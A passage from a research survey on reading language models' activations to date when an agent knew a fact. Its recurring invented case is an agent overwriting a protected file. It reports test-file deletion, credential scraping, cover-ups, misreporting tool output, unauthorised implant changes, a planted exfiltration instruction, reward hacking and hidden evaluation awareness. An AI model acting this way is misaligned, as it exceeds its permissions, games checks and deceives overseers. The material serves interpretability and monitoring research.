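On multiple-choice questions, the same study found the opposite. Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions after reasoning at length, and pooled probes read the whole prefix, as in the work of Boppana and colleagues. The study compared two probes at points where the next letter the model would mention differed from its final answer. Over 467 questions, the final-answer probe beat a guess at the most common letter by 0.628, while the next-letter probe beat its own baseline by 0.230. Even before the model had mentioned any letter, the final-answer probe beat the baseline by 0.402.

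Qwen3-8B got 102 of these questions wrong. On those, the probe picked the letter the model chose 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5% of the time. Someone who gave the correct answers would not have matched the model's choices, so this is better evidence that a probe can follow the model's own choice than the early readings of DeepSeek-R1 are. It isn't conclusive, since a tempting wrong option might mislead another model in the same way.

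The two targets aren't equally hard to learn, because the final answer stays the same throughout a run while the next letter keeps changing. The difference in scores therefore doesn't measure how much information about each the activations contain. The cause of the reversal is unknown because the model, task, tokens and probe type all changed at once. The researchers tried to separate these factors by testing two models on both tasks, but the next-name probes didn't train reliably on DecisionDepth. They treat this as a failure of the probes, not as evidence that the information was missing.

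### Applying the checks to the overwritten file

The probe in *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash* reads the activations just before the model writes a command, where the upcoming words are most likely to interfere. A version of that probe became more accurate over the last sixteen tokens before the tool call, the same span over which the DecisionDepth answer became readable.

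Suppose that at step 12 the agent writes, "I could overwrite `release.yaml` or add a separate override file." A probe trained to predict an overwrite fires just before the agent names the first option. The agent may be leaning towards the overwrite, or it may only be about to write the word. An investigator can train a second probe to predict which option the agent will name in the next 64 tokens, then test the first probe on runs where the option named differs from the action taken. Some of these runs would mention the overwrite but end in a request for approval, and others would mention the override file at that point but end in the overwrite. If the first probe's output matches the option named in these runs, the point at which it fires doesn't show when the agent decided.

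The probe for the protection itself is less likely to be reacting to words the agent is about to write. It fires at step 9, and the agent first mentions the protection at step 14, about 3,500 tokens later at 700 tokens per step. But at step 9 the agent may be about to write the file's name, perhaps to open the file, and the probe could be reacting to that. If so, the second probe should predict the name at that step.

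The investigator can also collect forced answers alongside both probes. At each read point, the investigator copies the run, asks one copy whether changing `release.yaml` needs approval, and makes another choose immediately between overwriting the file and leaving it alone. This forced choice differs from the restarts used to find the decisive step, because a restarted agent can keep reasoning and change its mind. Suppose the agent chooses to overwrite the file at step 12, to leave it alone at step 15, and to overwrite it at every step from 16. The commitment then dates to step 16 under a rule like Dalton's, applied to the agent's own choice instead of a correct answer, and the choice at step 12 doesn't count. The investigator could also replace the latest reasoning with neutral filler in a further copy, to measure how often the interruption alone produces an overwrite.

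The probe and the forced answer will sometimes disagree, and neither should be trusted over the other by default. When they differed early in reasoning on easy questions, the forced answer was right more often for DeepSeek-R1, while the probe was right more often for GPT-OSS. If the protection probe fires at step 9 and the copies first give the right answer at step 13, the investigator should report step 9 as the date the fact became decodable and step 13 as the date it became accessible.

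## Can an agent represent a fact and still not act on it?

In the invented run, a probe decodes at step 9 that `release.yaml` is protected, a copy of the agent questioned at step 13 reports this correctly, and the agent overwrites the file at step 18. Perhaps the agent preferred making the fix to following the rule, or perhaps the information never influenced its choice. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator has to estimate the agent's beliefs and preferences, then check whether its action fits both.

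### Splitting regret in two

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this question using gpt-oss-20b in a grid world like the one Arghal and colleagues used. To reach the goal, the agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door. The prompt shows the current grid but none of the earlier moves. The paper analyses 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

They trained probes to decode the agent's position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open, and combined the results into a probability $q(s)$ for each possible state $s$. To estimate preferences they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's choices to the values that would explain them. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated value, to the agent, of the state that follows when it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected regret of an action is

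$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s,a')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

This splits exactly into two parts, $\Delta = R + I$:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[Q(s,a')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s,a')\right] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[Q(s,a')\right]$$

$R$, the belief-action gap, is the value the agent loses by not taking the best action given its own uncertain belief. $I$, the value of perfect state information, is the further value the agent would gain by learning the true state before choosing.

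Suppose a probe puts the chance that `release.yaml` is protected at 90%, and the agent's past choices suggest these values:

| | Overwrite | Ask for approval |
|---|---|---|
| File protected (90%) | 0 | 10 |
| File free to edit (10%) | 10 | 6 |
| Expected value | 1 | 9.6 |

An agent that knew the file's status could always obtain 10. If the agent overwrites the file, $R = 9.6 - 1 = 8.6$ and $I = 10 - 9.6 = 0.4$, so almost all of the regret comes from acting against its belief. Now suppose the agent values a finished fix so highly that overwriting is worth 12 even when the file is protected. Overwriting then has the highest expected value, 11.8, and $R$ is zero, although the probe still decodes the protection equally well.

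The method derives the values from the agent's own choices, so it would miss an agent that always failed to use notices about protected files. That agent would look like one that likes overwriting them, and its gap would be close to zero.

### Reasoning narrowed the gap while decoded beliefs blurred

Okcu and colleagues compared the move the agent made after reasoning with the move it made when they forced it to choose before reasoning. The table shows averages over all the decisions.

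| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret $\Delta$ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The belief-action gap fell by over 40%, but the decoded beliefs became less precise. In states that the probes hadn't seen in training, the position probe identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

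Some of the fall in $R$ may have come from the blurring. When a belief is spread over many states, the expected values of the actions move closer together, so any action looks less bad. If the probe in the file example had put the chance of protection at 50%, the same overwrite would have had a gap of 3 instead of 8.6. Total regret fell by only 15%, and in the states new to the probes it fell only from 0.700 to 0.670. The value estimates are also rough. The researchers fitted them separately for the two conditions. With four moves to choose from, the estimates predicted 29.2% of new choices before reasoning and 45.2% after.

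The agent may still have kept track of where it was despite the blurring. The probes read the last three tokens of the reasoning, where the model is about to write a move, and attention can still retrieve the position from the grid in the prompt.

### Settled moves and blocked squares

Okcu and colleagues also forced the agent to choose a move at up to 80 points in each piece of reasoning. At the median, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where they could identify a sentence stating the agent's final choice, the preference had nearly always settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

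That lead is only over the stated conclusion. Only 37% of decisions settled before the agent had mentioned any candidate move, so a reader would often have already seen the eventual move under discussion. Nobody could have recognised the settling point at the time, because the preference switched six times on average before it settled, and even when the eventual move had a probability above 90%, the preference still changed later in 8.9% of cases.

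The model rarely changed its preferred move because it had corrected a belief. At successive points in its reasoning, the researchers asked it six questions about its current state, such as whether the square to its left was a wall. The model changed its preferred move 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with any answer going from wrong to right or from right to wrong. It switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six answers stayed correct.

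In the three clearest cases, the agent walked into a wall, yet the model correctly answered that the way was blocked when asked about the same grid. But the question names the direction, so it may have led the model to check a square it hadn't checked when choosing its move. The model could access the fact when asked, but this doesn't establish that the fact was active when the agent moved. The researchers selected these cases because they were failures, so we can't use them to estimate how common such failures are.

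Okcu and colleagues edited the model's reasoning to see what does control the move. They joined the prompt from one decision to the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model then gave the move matching the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60–0.67, and the move matching the prompt 0.13–0.17. They also tested adding a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. This switched the preferred move every time when the model's confidence in its eventual move was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when that confidence was at least 95%.

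Editing the activations had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the whole state of the last 12 reasoning tokens with the state from another decision transferred that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. However, the comparison favours the added sentence, because it names a move outright, while the researchers chose where to edit the activations based on how easily they could decode how settled the model was, not which move it had settled on.

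### A difference that the verdict ignored

Guard models show a similar gap between activations and output. A guard is a language model that reads a conversation or an agent's run and labels it safe or unsafe. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) tested three guards on 180 matched pairs of runs. The runs in each pair had the same messages and final tool call, and differed only in the called tool's schema, the text that defines its inputs. In one pair, the agent passes a user's password to a Twitter login tool. The safe schema names the inputs `username` and `password` and describes both. The unsafe schema names them `u` and `p` and describes neither, so it doesn't show which input takes the password.

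The guards' outputs ranked the unsafe run above the safe one no more often than chance. A direction computed from the activations of other pairs ranked them correctly up to 94% of the time in the guards and up to 98% in general-purpose models. When Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, the direction in Qwen3-4B ranked the edited run higher only 54.4% of the time, so it wasn't just detecting a stripped schema somewhere in the prompt.

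The guards may have represented only that the called tool had undocumented inputs, not that the run was unsafe. The label "unsafe" came from the benchmark, TraceSafe, and nobody reran the agents to see whether the vaguer schema caused harm. Ranking within pairs also ignores the size of a difference, so a tiny but consistent shift in the activations would be enough to reach 94%. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and declined towards the last one, where the guard produces its label, so at least part of it seems to fade before the output.

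Jiao and Anderson then built a monitor called TACIT, a probe trained on whole runs labelled safe or unsafe, and applied it to two unfinished runs. In one, a user asked for help optimising the settings of a neural implant, and the agent later changed the settings without authorisation. The table shows the monitor's score, and the alarm threshold is 0.5.

| Point in the run | Score |
|---|---|
| The user makes the request | 0.81 |
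| The agent asks for the patient's feedback | 0.82 |
| The feedback arrives: headaches and muscle twitching | 0.63 |
| The agent changes the settings | 0.90 |

In one run, the alarm sounded before the agent had done anything. A rule that dates a violation to the first time the score crosses the threshold would have dated this one to the user's request. Jiao and Anderson note that the same evidence appears in runs that end in a refusal, and suggest that a monitor would need a looser threshold early on. In the other run, the score rose from 0.31 at the user's request to 0.98 after the agent searched for a note, which contained an instruction to email the user's search history to a stranger. Like TRACES, TACIT reads the activations of an observer model, so neither rise shows when the agent itself knew.

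### When the probe is better informed than the choice

The way a study counts errors can also produce a measured gap. Cheng and colleagues compared whether a model needed a tool with whether it called one. They counted a tool as necessary even if the model failed only one of ten attempts without it. Across four models, tool calls did not match need on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8–41.8% of factual ones. In most of these cases a probe had correctly predicted the need, often with high confidence, so the researchers attribute the mismatch to the step from "cognition" to action.

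An accurate probe makes this result almost inevitable. Suppose a probe is right about the need on 90% of questions and the model's action matches the need on 60%. The probe's errors can account for at most 10 points of the 40-point mismatch, so on at least 30% of questions the probe is right and the action is wrong, whatever is happening inside the model. An equally accurate classifier that judged difficulty from the wording of the question would produce the same split.

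Some of the mismatch may be reasonable. Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2% of the arithmetic questions, which makes sense if an extra call has no downside. Still, letting the probe decide whether to call the tool reduced mismatches on new questions by 35–77%.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) measure how much more a model could earn by acting on what it represents. In their simplest game, a model repeatedly chooses A or B against an opponent who picks at random with fixed probabilities. They decoded those probabilities from the model's activations and calculated the best reply. In about 95% of games, this reply would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement.

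But the opponent's probabilities are close to a count of past moves, and a linear predictor given only the visible game information estimated them nearly as well as the probe did. The payoff test therefore doesn't depend on anything the model had worked out. The probes' success is more informative for quantities that require calculation, such as the game's equilibrium strategy, where the simple predictor stayed near chance. Sobotka and colleagues also found that probes were more accurate than the models' stated estimates in four of five tests. Yet best replies to the stated estimates would also have beaten the models' play, so the models didn't fully act even on what they reported.

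One cause was a preference for the letter A. The models often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best reply, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. When the researchers swapped the labels, the models still favoured A. Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt reduced this bias but didn't consistently raise payoffs. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model tested without probes, the gap between stated estimates and play largely closed in two-action games but reappeared in three-action games.

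### Right in the activations, wrong in the answer

A model can hold the right answer all the way to its output and still give a wrong one. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, illustrate this with a tiny example. Let the right answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the activation carry it perfectly. The model scores the two possible answers as

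$$S = (0,\; Z - 2)$$

The second score is −2 or −1, always below the first, so the model answers 0 every time. Whenever it is wrong, a probe on the activation is right. But anyone can also read $Z$ from the second score, so the information about $Z$ reaches the output without ever changing which score is higher.

In one set of experiments, models read a list of names paired with tasks, then some distracting text, and had to recall the task for one name. At the end of training, Pythia-1.4B answered 61.0% of one set of trials correctly. On the trials it got wrong, a probe recovered the right task 95.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a random choice from the list.

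Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether information about the right task was missing from the model's output scores. On a separate set of trials, they trained one decoder on the final activation and another on the scores for the candidate tasks. They detected no difference between the two decoders on the 193 errors in that set. The right task was the model's second choice in 43 of those errors. The decoders had only 20 training examples for each task, so a modest loss of information could have gone undetected.

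Strengthening the signal corrected most errors. In another set, pushing the activation towards the right task fixed 241 of 271 wrong answers, while a random push of the same size fixed 21. Pushing towards the task chosen by the probe fixed 174.

The researchers were interested in recall because of coding agents. In one collection of repair attempts, the agent opened a file that needed changing but never edited it in 27% of the failed attempts. The researchers don't claim that this failure has the same cause as a failure of recall.

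In the same study, as a model received further training on coding tasks, the accuracy of a probe fitted at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while probes refitted along the way fell only to 0.792. An investigator who tries to date an old incident by applying an old probe to an updated model could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent never registered the protection.

### Knowing about a test and not mentioning it

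Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, which misses any awareness the model doesn't mention. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the UK AI Security Institute in which a newer model was better able to recognise tests but mentioned them less. The rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% in Claude Opus 4.5 to 2.3% in Opus 4.6. But when the institute asked the models after an interaction, the rate at which they identified tests rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

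Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the same split in the activations of six open models. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a test or ordinary use. At its best layer in each model, the direction separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet a language-model judge detected no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark questions.

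Prompt by prompt, the probe's score hardly predicted the judge's, with correlations below 0.19. Heidari and colleagues read this as a dissociation between representation and expression, but the rarity of the remarks limits what the correlation could have been. If a fraction $p$ of answers contains a remark and the probe ranks all of those above all the others, the rank correlation is still only about

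$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

If each answer is counted separately, that value is 0.41 for the most talkative model, where $p$ was 6.1%, and 0.07 for the least talkative, where $p$ was 0.17%. Low correlations are therefore weak evidence of a split. The AUROC also has a weakness, because benchmark questions and users' messages differ in topic and style, and a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request.

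Heidari and colleagues also pushed four of the models along the direction. Pushing towards "test" raised the judge's average score, on a scale from 0 to 3, by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. So the direction can influence what a model writes when someone amplifies it. The base Olmo models already showed the separation before any training as assistants, which counts against the idea that a model must learn to conceal something before such a signal appears.

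A model that never mentions a test could still recognise it and behave better as a result. None of these measurements would distinguish that model from one that recognises the test but doesn't change its behaviour.

### Does a hidden marker give a known date?

Researchers can't check a probe for unspoken awareness unless they know when the model was aware. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a model for which they would know this. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models called X100 that write § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught Qwen to keep both the symbol and any talk of testing out of its reasoning.

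They then applied ten linear probes and two other activation-reading methods at points before the symbol appeared. They had built all of these on the original model, so none could simply have learned to predict the symbol. None reliably distinguished the answers with the symbol from those without it.

This could mean that the methods miss real awareness, or that the symbol doesn't track awareness well. The table shows how often the symbol appeared when the model was told in its prompt only that it was an X100, and when it was also told that it was being evaluated.

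| Material | Told only that it is an X100 | Also told it is being evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks for agents) | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Agentic Misalignment (agent scenarios) | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The symbol responds to the idea of evaluation, since explicitly stating that the task is an evaluation sharply raises its rate on HarmBench. Without that statement, it appears mainly on questions that look like exams, so it may often reflect their format. In the agent tasks, it is almost absent even when the prompt includes the statement. Its absence from an agent's run is therefore poor evidence that the model was unaware of being evaluated.

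For dating, there is a further problem. Donnelly and colleagues define the moment of recognition as the first token at which awareness is active:

$$t' = \min\{t : E(x, y_{<t}) = 1\}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the text generated before token $t$, and $E$ is 1 when the model recognises a test. The only observed evidence of recognition is the symbol, which comes in the final answer, after the reasoning. If the symbol accurately reports recognition, the model recognised the test at some point before writing it. The symbol therefore gives the latest possible date for recognition, and a probe could detect recognition at any earlier point without contradicting that date.

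A modified experiment could narrow the range. Researchers could place the only clue to the test at a known step, say step 6, and compare the run with a copy that lacks the clue. They could then stop the run at each later step and make the model answer immediately. If the symbol first appeared at step 10, an accurate probe should fire somewhere from step 6 to step 10. Interrupting the model might bring out the symbol, so researchers would need to interrupt the copies without the clue in the same way.

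A probe that passed might still not work on ordinary models. Training has linked this model's recognition to writing the symbol, so a probe could pass by detecting preparation to write it. Unspoken awareness in ordinary models may have no such link to a visible output.

### Four explanations for the overwrite

Suppose the file's protected status can be decoded at step 9, but the agent still overwrites the file. The studies suggest four explanations, which would lead to different results if the invented case were rerun.

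| Explanation | What reruns should show |
|---|---|
| The fact doesn't reach the choice | Repeating the notice just before the command prevents most overwrites |
| Something outweighs the fact | Repeating the notice changes little, but removing the pressure to pass the test prevents overwrites |
| The fact is too weak | The notice lowers the probability of an overwrite, but not enough to change the preferred action |
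| The model doesn't use what the probe reads | Removing that information from the activations changes nothing |

The usual explanation for these gaps is that what the agent represents doesn't reach its choice of action. This fits the wall hits, the guards' fading signal, and the nearly perpendicular directions that Cheng and colleagues found for needing a tool and calling one. But perpendicular directions don't rule out a connection, because later computation can turn one into the other. In the games, putting the estimate directly into the prompt didn't reliably help, so failure to reach the choice can't have been the whole problem there.

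The preference for the letter A is the clearest case of something outweighing a fact, and it is a habit rather than a goal. An agent trained to finish coding tasks might have a similar habit of editing whichever file makes the test pass. The difference matters for blame because if a goal outweighed the protection, the agent took the rule into account and went against it, whereas a habit might have produced the same command without the agent weighing the rule at all.

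A weak signal is the explanation with the best direct support in the recall experiments, where a push along the right direction usually corrected the answer, although in most errors the right task wasn't the model's second choice. A weak signal would also make the onset date misleading. A probe trained on many runs can pick up a faint signal at step 9, so the fact could be decodable long before the signal was strong enough to change a command.

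The model may not use the information the probe reads. This possibility is the hardest to exclude, and it applies to every study here that relies on a probe alone. It is least plausible where pushing along the probe's direction changed behaviour as expected, as in the recall task. In the simplest game, pushing the model's estimate of its opponent moved its play towards the target in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. Even these results show only that the model can respond to an amplified signal, and it may not have been responding to that signal without amplification.

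## Do other ways of reading a model give the same date?

The onset at step 9 of the invented run comes from one linear probe, which can detect only the property its training labels described. Other methods read the same activations without such labels, or translate them into sentences. The owner of `release.yaml` might trust the date more if these methods also gave step 9, although each dates something slightly different and some can produce a convincing answer from the visible text alone.

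### When a word becomes the model's own prediction

To choose its next token, a language model multiplies the last layer's activation by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this final step early, to the activation $h_\ell$ after some layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

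Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before $W_U$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Middle layers may hold information in a different form from the last layer, so the tuned lens first replaces $h_\ell$ with $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$. Researchers fit $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer so that the resulting prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

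Neither lens needs labelled runs. At a single token, a lens shows the layer at which one word becomes the model's top prediction. Across a run, it shows the first token at which a word such as "protected" ranks among the top predictions. This dates when the model is ready to write the word, which may be later than when it represents the fact. For example, the agent might represent the protection at step 9 while it is about to write a file path, and the lens would then show the path. "Protected" might not appear until just before the agent mentions it at step 14, which wouldn't contradict the probe's earlier date.

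A lens can describe an activation only as a weighted mix of tokens, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. No single token means "this file must not change without approval". The tuned lens can also date knowledge to too early a layer. Researchers fit it to the model's final prediction, so it may pick up cues that correlate with a word before the model has computed the word itself.

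### Turning activations into sentences

Patchscopes make a model describe an activation. A researcher writes a prompt with a placeholder, such as a request to explain the word "X", puts the activation under study in the placeholder's position and lets the model continue. This works without further training, but the model hasn't been trained to interpret an activation in place of a word, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that trained decoders do substantially better.

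An activation oracle is one such decoder, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million training examples, with activations taken a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the layers. An investigator could give an oracle the activations from step 9 and ask whether any restriction applies to the file. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the question shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%, and that the oracles gave confident, made-up answers cued by the question.

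Their own method, the natural language autoencoder, needs neither questions nor labelled facts. One adapted copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a short description $z$. A second adapted copy, the reconstructor, turns $z$ back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Training rewards both for making the error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ small. The trained autoencoders for three Claude models recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

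The error measures whether a description is enough to rebuild the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a false description can also be enough. Suppose agents' activations look much the same whenever they have just read a stern notice. The reconstructor could then identify that state from the phrase "planning to ignore a rule", even if the agent had no such plan.

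Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues taught the verbalizer to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was given only the text and had to guess what a model reading it would be "thinking about". That stage alone recovered 30–40% of the variation. A good part of the final figure may therefore come from describing the text well, and the style of the descriptions comes from Opus's guesses about what happens inside a model.

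### Does the decoder read the activation or the text?

An activation contains much information about the text before it, so a decoder can partly reconstruct that text and then reason about it as any reader would. This problem is known as text inversion. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), a language model that saw only the input text matched or beat the decoders on the tasks researchers had used to evaluate them. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained decoders to rebuild the source text. A decoder based on Qwen3-4B answered questions about Llama 3.1 8B's activations slightly better than one based on Llama itself, so the decoder didn't need to be based on the model under study.

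For the protected file, a decoder might recover the notice from the activation at step 9 and infer that the agent knows about it. The text would support that inference, but this would not be evidence that the agent had made the inference itself.

The best evidence against text inversion comes from models trained to hide a secret word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers to twelve such models, made by training three versions of each of four base models to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The three versions received the same user message, yet their descriptions named different words, so the decoder must have used something besides the text. But training had put the secret into the weights, where it stayed for the whole run, so the test doesn't show that a decoder can detect when an agent takes in a fact from a tool's output. The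 descriptions also named the word at only 14–27% of positions, so a reading at one token would usually have missed it.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's age group, native language or historical period, with 32 wordings of the question. For almost every wording, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. This suggests that its activations contained decodable information that it couldn't fully access when answering from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either source, so a stronger reader wouldn't have needed the activations.

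Decoders have been less useful for working out why a model acted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave AI agents a transcript and asked them to predict how changes to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. With the transcript alone, three agents reached AUROCs of 0.79–0.82. No tool for reading activations improved on this, and one agent did significantly worse when it had a natural language autoencoder or sparse autoencoder features. A decoder's output might therefore mention the protection at step 9 without helping anyone judge whether the notice affected the overwrite.

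### How decoders date a thought

The clearest early reading in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the coming language well before the model began writing in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that the training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated replies, and they later found such data. This supports the readings better than their plausibility alone would, because the explanation led the researchers to evidence outside the activations.

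In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to compute a sum with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the tool's output, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch at that token and had not planned to deceive.

That conclusion depends on the decoder's descriptions not mentioning the plan at the earlier tokens, which is weak evidence. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, it sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions did not mention this suspicion even at tokens next to those remarks. The decoder could therefore also miss a plan that was present several tokens earlier.

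The choice of token and layer also affects the date. In Bazzani and Mossing's models with a secret word, the word appeared far more often in descriptions of activations from the start of the assistant's turn than from anywhere else. In another test, Qwen3-8B had to look up a fact with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it made one up without saying so. Descriptions included hints of this, such as "mock license records", about equally often throughout the invented passage. Averaging the activations over a longer stretch made the hint easier to detect until the stretch extended beyond the passage. However, averaging also makes the date less precise, because a reading averaged over 256 tokens can't show which of them mattered.

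Bazzani and Mossing inserted a concept at layer 12 of the same model, and their decoder named it more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, where the decoder was trained. Longer training doesn't necessarily help either, since the descriptions became less informative about a passage's historical period after the first 100 rounds, even as the reconstructions improved.

A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which limits how finely an investigator can search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The invented run has 28,000 tokens, at 700 per step, so a full reading would produce 14 million tokens of description. Reading one token per step takes only 40 descriptions, but could easily miss the token where the protection is readable.

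Someone then has to decide which descriptions count. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than specific details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Requiring a claim to recur therefore removes some false dates, just as requiring a probe's score to stay past its threshold does. Some descriptions are too generic to check, including about half of the oracles' free-text answers in a test on safety tasks cited by *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026).

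### Features learned without the label

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Hardy and Padó used, learns a large set of directions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$ and approximates each activation as a sum in which only a few of the strengths $f_i$ differ from zero:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each direction is a feature. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features, so no one has to decide in advance to look for a property such as "protected". Afterwards, a person or a language model names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

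A feature's date is the first token at which $f_i$ rises above some threshold. The least reliable part of this method is the feature's name. Šekrst and Geld note that a name can predict when a feature is active but describe only something that accompanies its real role. A feature named "restriction" might respond to any official-sounding line, or it might become active at step 6 only because the agent is reading a notice about a restriction. The set of features can also be incomplete, so the absence of a suitable feature doesn't show that the activation lacks the information.

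Searching many features produces false dates, much as trying many layers does. If each of 20 independent features exceeded its threshold in 1% of ordinary runs, at least one would do so in about 18% of ordinary runs.

### An early signal in Llama and a late one in Qwen

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, used features to follow reward hacking, in which a model games the criteria that score its work instead of doing the task. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B. For each, they trained a "hack" version on examples of gaming and a "control" version on ordinary instructions. At each of the last four layers, they passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, standardised the feature strengths, compressed them with principal component analysis (which keeps the combinations that vary most)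 and trained a logistic regression to tell which version had produced them:

$$p_{t,\ell} = \sigma\left(w_\ell \cdot \mathrm{PCA}_\ell\left(\mathrm{Std}_\ell\left(\mathrm{SAE}_\ell(h_{t,\ell})\right)\right) + b_\ell\right)$$

A response's score is the average of $p_{t,\ell}$ over its tokens and the four layers. Wilhelm and colleagues then tested further versions with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples in their training data, and scores rose with that share. When the models answered directly, the classifier's labels for versions trained with any hacking examples agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with F1 scores (which combine precision and the share of hacks caught) of 0.76–0.96.

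Wilhelm and colleagues also tracked the score through up to 512 tokens of reasoning. It started high and fell in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen. In Falcon, it rose late for versions with few hacking examples and stayed more even for the others. They conclude that monitors can often identify misaligned internal states well before the final answer.

The training labels don't support reading these curves as dates. Every token from the hack version counted as a hack, even if the model was still restating the question or answering honestly. A perfect classifier for these labels would score the hack version 1 from its first token, whatever the model did later. Llama's high early score may therefore show which version was running, and its decline may mean only that the two versions became harder to tell apart as the reasoning continued. Wilhelm and colleagues describe the pattern as a broad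 shift in policy, not a decision made at one moment.

GPT-4o judged only complete answers, so there is no record of when a hack began within a response. A fairer test would compare responses within the hack version that game the criteria with those that don't, and would label the first token where the gaming becomes visible. The experiments also used single responses, so even a valid date would not be evidence about the steps of an agent's run.

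### Readings taken during real misconduct

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes readings from incidents in which earlier versions of the model, acting as agents, misbehaved without being trained to. The researchers took these readings with sparse autoencoder features and an activation verbalizer.

| What the agent did | Point in the run | What the readers picked up | Anthropic's interpretation |
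|---|---|---|---|
| Searched a running process for credentials | From the first inspection, growing during a scan of its memory | Features for security risks and data leaks | The model represented the act as risky, but there was no clear evidence that it knew the act was wrong |
| Emptied files because it had no tool to delete them | While considering the plan | A feature named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" | The model represented ignoring the implied restriction as wrong |
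| Submitted an answer it had been told not to look up | After the answer appeared in a search result | Features for cheating and privileged information | The exposure was an accident, but the cover-up was knowing |
| Deleted a test file it had been told not to modify | While deliberating and just after the deletion | Descriptions of a grader, but no matching feature | The model was reasoning about grading without writing it down |

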